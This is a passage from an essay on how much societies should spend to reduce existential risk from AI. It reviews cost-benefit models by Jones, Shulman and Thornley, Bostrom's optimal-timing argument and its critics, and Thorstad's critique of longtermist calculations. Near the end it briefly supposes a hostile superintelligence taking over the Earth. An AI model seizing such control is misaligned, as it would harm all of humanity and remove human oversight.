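Here y is income, u is the satisfaction from consuming the income left after spending x, δ(x) is the probability of extinction at that level of spending, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. Spending should rise until the satisfaction lost by spending one more dollar equals the expected value gained from the lower risk of extinction.

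The model addresses the objection about income because nobody in it can spend more than they earn, and each dollar they give up hurts more than the one before. Recommended spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year in the full model, compared with 40 per cent in a linear approximation that ignores these features and the diminishing returns to mitigation.

In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, and spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained. Jones varies these assumptions one at a time.

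| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |

More effective mitigation can reduce the optimal amount of spending, because less money is needed to achieve the same reduction in risk. If mitigation is ineffective enough, the optimal amount is zero. In the baseline case, this happens if either the share of the risk that mitigation can remove or the effect of spending a year's GDP on it falls to one-fifth of its baseline value.

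Nobody has measured either number, so Jones runs 10 million simulations in which the effect of spending a year's GDP is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 99 per cent. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations. The simulations show how much the answer depends on the guesses, though they don't make the guesses more accurate. They also leave out the possibility that the spending makes AI more dangerous.

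Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. He called this "optimal" in an early draft and later softened the wording to "can be justified". One per cent is more than 310 billion dollars a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that nobody can give the exact figure, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

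### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The baseline result fails the cost-benefit test that motivates it, because the cost is about four times the benefit. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP costs each person about 13,400 dollars a year, or 134,000 dollars over the decade. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars a life.

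The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model includes the reduction in risk from ten years of spending, but subtracts the consumption lost in only one of those years. Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The best choice at a 1 per cent risk is then to spend nothing, which is the result Jones reports for a 0.1 per cent risk. The 15.8 per cent of GDP becomes the answer for a 10 per cent risk, and the answer for a 5 per cent risk is 8.3 per cent.

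The model doesn't support the claim that a 1 per cent risk is enough to justify enormous spending, but Jones's conclusion may still hold for people who think the risk is higher. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Somebody who accepts either figure, treats it as the risk of extinction and shares Jones's view of how well mitigation works should still favour enormous spending.

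### What asteroid defence implies

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main point but doubts that the value of a statistical life describes what societies will pay to avoid extinction. She notes that Jones treats extinction as the sum of many single deaths. Also, people who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves first, whereas a country that makes AI safer protects every other country too.

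She tests this with asteroids. She guesses that American work on deflecting them has cut the risk from 2.4 to 1.2 in a million a year, at a cost of about $3 billion. Over ten years, that averts 340 million × 0.000012, or about 4,100 expected American deaths. On these figures, the government paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people who will be ten years older when the danger arrives.

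Her figure is probably too low. About 40 per cent of the risk comes from asteroids that could destroy a city, but in the calculation, any of these that lands in the US kills the country's whole population. Leaving them out raises the figure to about 1.2 million dollars, which is still far below Jones's.

People may care about extinction even when governments spend little to prevent it. In a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that voters may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that governments may leave the cost to others. Both problems could be worse for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion and a country that slows down gives its rivals a chance to profit. Jones's model has a single decision-maker, so it can't address the second problem, although Jones raises the possibility of taxing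 AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Shulman and Thornley's 400 billion dollars

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask for much less money. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), they argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's risk estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

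They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. At 7 million dollars a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is

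330 million × 0.00055 × 7 million dollars ≈ 1.27 trillion dollars.

Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves 646 billion dollars, well above the cost. They consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. With that cut, a value of 11.8 million dollars a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

This argument largely avoids the problem of scale. A cut of 0.055 percentage points over a decade is about 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the risks that economists study, and the package costs about 1,200 dollars a person over the decade. People could afford it, and the calculation doesn't extrapolate their willingness to pay far beyond what the studies measured.

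The estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points has much weaker support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the available evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more space. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. If it cut the risk by 0.01 points, its costs would exceed its benefits even on their favourable figures.

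Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. That calculation uses the record of past pandemics and needs no forecast of an unprecedented disaster.

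AI safety has no such record, and it accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. A government could sensibly buy the whole package for its protection against pandemics without knowing whether the AI research works. But on the cautious figures, the AI share would need to lower the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.15 basis points to pay for itself.

### What one basis point might cost

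The assumptions about effectiveness differ far more than the values of life do.

| Source | Implied cost of one basis point, in dollars |
|---|---|
| Zhang's range for philanthropic projects | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, with a cut of 0.5 points | 8 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, with a cut of 0.1 points | 40 billion |
| Jones's baseline, for the first basis point | 900 billion |

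At 10 million dollars a life, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth 330 billion dollars to Americans. For the catastrophes Shulman and Thornley consider, which might leave four people in nine alive, the figure is about 180 billion. Spending therefore passes the test easily in the first three rows and fails in the last. These results would be the same at 7 million or 14.2 million dollars a life.

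Jones's pessimistic figure partly reflects the size of the programme. The most useful 10 billion dollars of research could achieve far more per dollar than Jones's smooth curve allows, while the 300th billion might achieve almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley estimated that, when they wrote, the world was spending less than 100 million dollars a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. One per cent of US GDP is over 3,000 times as much, so even good evidence about today's projects would be of little use in judging spending on that scale.

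### How much a democracy should pay

Shulman and Thornley also think a government should fund every measure that passes the cost-benefit test, plus whatever its citizens will pay for out of moral concern, but no more. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors.

They reject a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Such a policy could justify higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters would stop supporting a government that adopted it. They want people who give great weight to the distant future to accept this limit permanently, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens' preferences. They expect the limit to reduce safety only slightly, because the most effective measures would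 pass the ordinary test and later ones would add less. For example, if safer laboratories and an early-warning system would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first one adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points and the second 0.25.

The American government now relies less on cost-benefit analysis, which weakens one of their arguments, that it is already a standard tool and officials would only have to apply it more widely. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* says the Trump administration has effectively replaced the test for new rules with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 EPA decided to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution, and to count only the costs to industry. An agency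 that doesn't put a dollar value on deaths from air pollution seems unlikely to start doing so for deaths from AI.

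## Counting the deaths that occur while AI is delayed

Slowing AI down might lead to more deaths as well as financial losses. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, then each day of delay results in nearly 170,000 deaths that AI would have prevented.

Each year 62 million people die, or 0.76 per cent of the 8.2 billion alive. A year's delay therefore has to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as are lost during that year. One basis point of extinction risk equals 820,000 expected deaths, or about five days of ordinary deaths.

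| Delay | Ordinary deaths meanwhile | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 850,000 | 1 basis point |
| 30 days | 5.1 million | 6 basis points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this comparison to argue for developing AI faster. Its writer would accept a year's delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one, because by the writer's estimate nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At today's death rate the figure would be 620 million, still far more than the 82 million expected deaths that a one-point cut would prevent. Most people who accept the comparison would agree about both examples, but they disagree about how much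 a year's delay would reduce the risk. The writer thinks the reduction would be very small, because aeroplanes and anaesthesia became safer through use rather than through waiting.

The break-even figure of 0.76 points depends on AI ending nearly all deaths as soon as it arrives. If AI prevented only half of them, the figure would be 0.38. A lag before the cures reach everyone matters less than one might expect, since delaying AI by a year would still delay the cures by a year. The figure also depends on the launch going well. If the launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, people who die waiting lose only an 80 per cent chance of rescue, and the break-even figure falls to 0.61.

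### Bostrom's 97 per cent

Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His earlier work treated extinction as uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives, but this paper sets those lives aside. The paper takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count morally.

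Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play goes on living, while everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

His simplest model needs two numbers. The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk at that level, the average person would live another 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007, rounded). Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

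(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.971.

On these assumptions, someone who wants to maximise their expected years of life would accept any extinction risk below about 97 per cent. The limit changes if AI extends life by less, or if it also improves the quality of life.

| Years left after a successful launch | Limit if life is no better | If it is twice as good | If it is ten times as good |
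|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The model assumes that everyone gets the average number of remaining years. If only one person in ten gets the treatment and the rest still have 40 years, the average is 176 years and the limit is still as high as 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would be running that risk without gaining any extra years.

### How long to wait for safer AI

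Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk over time, while people go on dying. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p₀ the extinction risk of launching today, and r the rate at which research reduces that risk. The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

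The first term covers the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is one or less.

Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about two percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people die, and a launch would have had an 80 per cent chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also about 2 per cent of people. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

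An early launch is better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The best delay is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly. Bostrom then discounts future years by 3 per cent a year. To this he adds the assumption that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and then that extra years matter less to people who already have many.

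| Starting risk | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay, counting years equally | With discounting | With better lives too | With diminishing value too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 8 months | None | 4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
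| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, they are worth about 33 years of present life, compared with 18 for an ordinary lifespan. The 97 per cent limit in the simplest model then falls to 44 per cent. Better lives after the launch favour launching earlier, since an impatient person wants them to start soon. But if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is still best whenever the risk is above 34 per cent, even if those lives would be infinitely good.

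In the models, the best launch date often comes while the risk is still high. In the third row, which includes all the complications, the remaining risk at that date is about 21 per cent, or 1.7 billion expected deaths.

They also exaggerate how quickly people die. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 means 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years. Bostrom's rule for whether to launch now depends on the current death rate, which is actually 0.76 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year and all years count equally, using the actual rate lowers the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best from 19 per cent to 6 per cent. For an initial risk of 20 per cent, it lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly a decade.

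### Hurrying to the capability and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their work. In his example, they reduce risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. A pause of 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half. At 5 per cent a year, the rate he assumes before the system exists, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years.

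If the capability is five years away and launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, the best policy in the model is to pause for about nine months once the capability arrives. If the decision-maker could also shorten the five years, the best policy would be to reach the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice follows almost directly from the assumed burst of progress, which nobody has observed yet. It also requires a developer that is able to pause. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only months apart, so a company that hurried to the capability might have no time left to pause.

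He also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know the starting risk but can test the system as it improves. The tests help only if someone is willing to act on a bad result. In one scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the pause by two years and slightly raise the risk, because the decision-maker launches sooner when a system keeps passing.

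### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can just choose a launch date, and an attempt to impose a pause could backfire. It might drive AI development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or require a system of control that outlasts its purpose. A temporary pause might become permanent. Hardware might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced in a dangerous leap when the pause ended. He grants that campaigns for a pause could also do good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

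The best launch date also differs between people. An old or seriously ill person has little time to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for better odds. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because sick or poor people have less to lose and often less time left.

Nick Bostrom defended *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in a long discussion of the paper's forum version. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that it is the view he would endorse overall. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

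### Killing 97 per cent for certain

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of doom in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, since both mean about 8 billion expected deaths.

One reader thought this discredited the argument. Almost everyone would be appalled by a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. But the gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because the plan leaves about 250 million survivors who could have descendants, and the gamble probably leaves nobody. The reader added that the later models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, the best time to launch under the timing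 model is when the risk is still 32 per cent, which counts the same as the certain death of 2.6 billion people.

Bostrom replied that 97 per cent is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. Such a lottery would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and many people object to that inequality.

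His first answer is fair, but it doesn't address the 32 per cent risk. The point about inequality is a reason to prefer a shared fate, as in the collider dispute, where spreading a danger evenly could conflict with counting deaths. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is less convincing, because a developer that launches at a 32 per cent risk has itself created the danger.

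### People who care about more than their own years

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things that existing people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view can include these wishes, because the people who have them are alive now.

Bostrom answered that concern for family may lead parents to want a later launch for their children's sake, and children to want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He thought superintelligence could make the world easier to understand. He said the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write.

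That omission matters a great deal, as another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* showed by rerunning the timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. The extinction risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6. The sacrifice would be very uneven, because people who died during the 11 years would lose everything they might have gained, while those who lived to see the launch would have better odds.

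Bostrom and his critics also disagreed about how much societies value the future. One critic pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries and that practically any politician would consider human extinction a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Both observations are true, but the reader's calculation shows that a fairly small concern for future generations is enough to change the answer.

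### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine would make a long delay much more attractive. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

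He tests an extreme version in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as developers have the capability. In the scenario where they already have it and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If future years also lose only 1.5 per cent of their value annually, the best pause is about 15 years.

A commenter objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never says how likely a breakthrough in life-extending medicine is. His main results therefore assume no improvement in ordinary medicine. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause late rather than early. He still gave no probability, so a reader who thinks a breakthrough fairly likely within 20 years can't tell from his tables how much longer to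 wait.

### Häggström on consent

Olle Häggström was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls its restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He worries that Bostrom can publish an argument for haste and, when challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the one that includes future generations.

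Häggström doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the model. He thinks most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom himself observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Häggström also points out that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk. It does so only if waiting would make AI no safer and distant years count as much as near ones.

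Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. He accepts that asking every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom had told Kulveit that an analysis of the risks can inform a choice no matter who makes it. So can a doctor's advice, but the doctor still needs the patient's permission to operate.

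Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. Its slogans are easy to repeat, and in February 2026 the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract, including the surgery comparison and the line about the harbour, in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract mentions the "person-affecting stance", but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily take the conclusion as advice about what to do overall.

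### One per cent a year for a century

Someone who counts only people now alive might slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. This is close to the 0.76 points at which the expected lives saved by delay equal the lives lost to it. Critics of this rule reply that a society that accepted a 1 per cent chance of extinction for every year gained would probably destroy itself. Extinction would become more likely than not after 69 years, and its chance within a century would be about 63 per cent (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100). Even at 0.76 per cent a year, the chance within a century would be 53 per cent. Ordinary deaths at the same yearly rate don't threaten humanity, because new people are born.

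A defender of the rule can answer that people would make this trade only once. If superintelligence ended ageing, the death rate would fall to about 0.07 per cent a year, and by the same reasoning nobody should then accept more than 0.07 percentage points of extinction risk to bring the next improvement forward by a year. This is a good answer if the first technology does end ageing, but not if a society takes the risk with one technology after another and people still grow old each time.

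### One delay, counted in four ways

Suppose a company could launch superintelligence today with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, or wait a year and launch it with a risk of 9.5 per cent. Waiting averts 0.005 × 8.2 billion = 41 million expected deaths. But 62 million people die during that year, and a launch today would have had a 90 per cent chance of saving them, so waiting also adds about 56 million expected deaths.

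| What is counted | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, if AI ends nearly all of them | 41 million | 56 million | Launch |
| Deaths, if AI prevents half of them | 41 million | 28 million | Wait |
| Years of life, if everyone gains 1,400 | 57 billion | 78 billion | Launch |
| Years of life, if AI cures diseases but people still age | 1.6 billion | 0.6 billion | Wait |

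The last row assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live and that someone saved from death this year, who is usually old, gains ten years. The multiplication is correct in every row, and every row uses the same probability of extinction. The conclusion depends on what AI would do for the people it saves and on whether the calculation counts deaths or lost years.

The first row also gives no weight to humanity's survival beyond the people now alive. Waiting comes out 15 million lives worse than launching in that row, but it lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. If someone thinks the end of humanity would be as bad as losing 3 billion lives in addition to the 8.2 billion people it would kill, they should be indifferent between launching and waiting. Anyone who thinks it would be worse should wait.

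## Counting people not yet born

Three billion lives is a small number beside the estimates of how many people could still be born. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for 100 years, there is room for

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives,

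or ten thousand trillion. Bostrom then considered a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million. Multiplied by 10¹⁶, this cut is worth 100 million lives. Multiplied by the 8.2 billion people now alive, it averts 82 expected deaths. A basis point is 10,000 times larger, so on Bostrom's figures it is worth a trillion lives instead of 820,000.

Almost all of that trillion are people who would never be born, rather than people who would die, and counting them requires some assumptions about value. Bostrom assumes that lives are usually good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and that it counts the same whether or not the person exists yet. He presents these assumptions as a simplified version of one class of moral theories and doesn't defend them. People who hold the person-affecting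 view reject the last one, so they still multiply by 8.2 billion.

In his paper on colliders, Kent had made a rougher estimate of 10¹⁷ lives, assuming a population of 10 billion, close to today's. With that multiplier, the supernova bound on RHIC allows an expected loss of 2 billion lives instead of 120, and Kent's limit on an acceptable yearly risk falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²². He found some support in British radiation policy, which gives people living at any future time at least as much protection as people living now. But that policy concerns people who will exist and could be harmed by leaking waste. It gives no reason to think it would be bad if they were never born. Kent saw the problem and asked who is harmed, the descendants who never exist or the people who are deprived of descendants. He thought both are, and conceded that both answers raise difficulties.

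Bostrom's larger estimates, which include other planets and minds that run on computers, reach 10⁵² lives. He gives that figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and multiplies it by a cut in risk of 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but Bostrom prints a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, since either number far outweighs any ordinary good deed.

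### The risk in one century and the risk over a billion years

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's assumptions about value for the sake of argument but disputes the probability. He points out that the 10¹⁶ people would live over ten million centuries, and each century has its own chance of extinction. To gain 10⁻⁸ of all those lives, an action must raise humanity's chance of surviving the whole period by 10⁻⁸. But people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few.

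Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving all ten million is (1 − r) to the power of 10,000,000. For this to be even 10⁻⁸,

10,000,000 × ln(1 − r) ≥ ln(10⁻⁸) = −18.42,

so r can be at most about 0.00000184, or a little under two in a million. If the risk varies from century to century, its average still has to stay below this figure. Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, which is the answer for a survival chance of 10⁻⁷. The discrepancy doesn't matter, because the estimates he compares it with put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about 100,000 times higher. At a constant 20 per cent, the chance of lasting a billion years is a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros.

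Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's tiny change is an enormous one, since every later generation would have to keep the risk extraordinarily low. In the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord objected that the action Bostrom is valuing doesn't have to bring about that low risk, because other people might do so later. The action only has to help humanity survive until then.

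Ord is right about this, but the calculation must still include the chance that later generations succeed. A reader of a shorter version of Thorstad's argument, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gave an example. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. People today can affect only the first number. To add 10⁻⁸ to the chance of lasting a billion years, they must raise the 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, because 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁸. On these figures, gaining Bostrom's 100 million lives takes a change of 0.01 percentage points, which is 10,000 times the cut he described. Even so, 100 million is over 100 times the 820,000 deaths averted among people alive today.

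### Other dangers and fewer births

Thorstad's second objection is that saving humanity from one danger leaves it exposed to all the others. If every century carries a risk r, humanity can expect to last 1/r centuries in total if it survives this one, counting this one. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by one basis point, assuming a billion people are alive at a time, as in Bostrom's scenario.

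| Risk in every century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives gained per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 million | 100 billion |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 1 trillion |

With today's population, the figure in the first row would be 4.1 million. So for someone who expects a 20 per cent risk in every century, counting future people makes reducing the risk by a basis point five times as valuable, not a million times.

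In the table, a basis point of risk reduction is worth 200 times as much at a constant risk of 0.1 per cent as at 20 per cent. This is the opposite of the usual assumption that a high risk is a reason to spend more on reducing it. Ord had made much the same point in his book *The Precipice*.

The correction can change which projects look worthwhile. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending 250 billion dollars to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its existing level. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and in their most favourable case each year of life cost about 12 cents. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to 50 dollars. If the money lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to 250 dollars, more than the roughly 100 dollars he gives for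 the best global health charities.

Thorstad's third objection is that Bostrom bases his figure on how many people the Earth could support, while people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could afford. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would then save at most 3 million expected lives, even if there were no other risks.

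Some people expect groups with high fertility to reverse the decline, or technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable diapers didn't stop it falling elsewhere. This is good evidence about the next century or two, but much weaker evidence about the next million years. A fertility rate that stayed at 1.66 forever would itself lead to extinction. Ord thought the number of people the Earth can support was a poor guide to the long-run population, but probably a better one than today's trends extended over millions of years.

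### A time of perils

The risk can be high in some centuries even if the average is below two in a million. Humanity could face a 20 per cent risk in each of 82 centuries and none afterwards, and still have about a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they first gain the power to destroy themselves, and that those which learn to control this power become fairly safe.

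Thorstad models this idea in *High risk, low reward*. The risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s, for good. If v is the number of lives in a century, taking c off this century's risk gains

c × v × { [1 − (1 − r)^N]/r + (1 − r)^(N−1) × (1 − s)/s } lives.

The first term in the curly brackets covers the dangerous centuries. The second is the chance of surviving the rest of them, multiplied by the number of safe centuries humanity can then expect. The next table converts Thorstad's results into lives per basis point, assuming that r is 20 per cent and that a billion people are alive at any time.

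| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |
| 5 centuries | 4.4 million | 41 million | 410 million |
| 10 centuries | 1.8 million | 14 million | 135 million |
| 20 centuries | 640,000 | 1.9 million | 15 million |
| 50 centuries | 500,000 | 500,000 | 520,000 |

So the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent risk of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to devote a great deal to surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

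Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would cut the risk a thousandfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas the dangers that worry most people come from new technology. The model also requires societies to divide their resources optimally, but they have neglected these risks so far. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

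Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, which he considers too large for the paper. AI might do this, for example, by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other danger. Many people who worry about AI find this the most plausible route to lasting safety, so his criticism does not address the version of the reply that matters most to them. But an entity with that much control could also be the permanent oppressive regime that Greaves counts among existential catastrophes.

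### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

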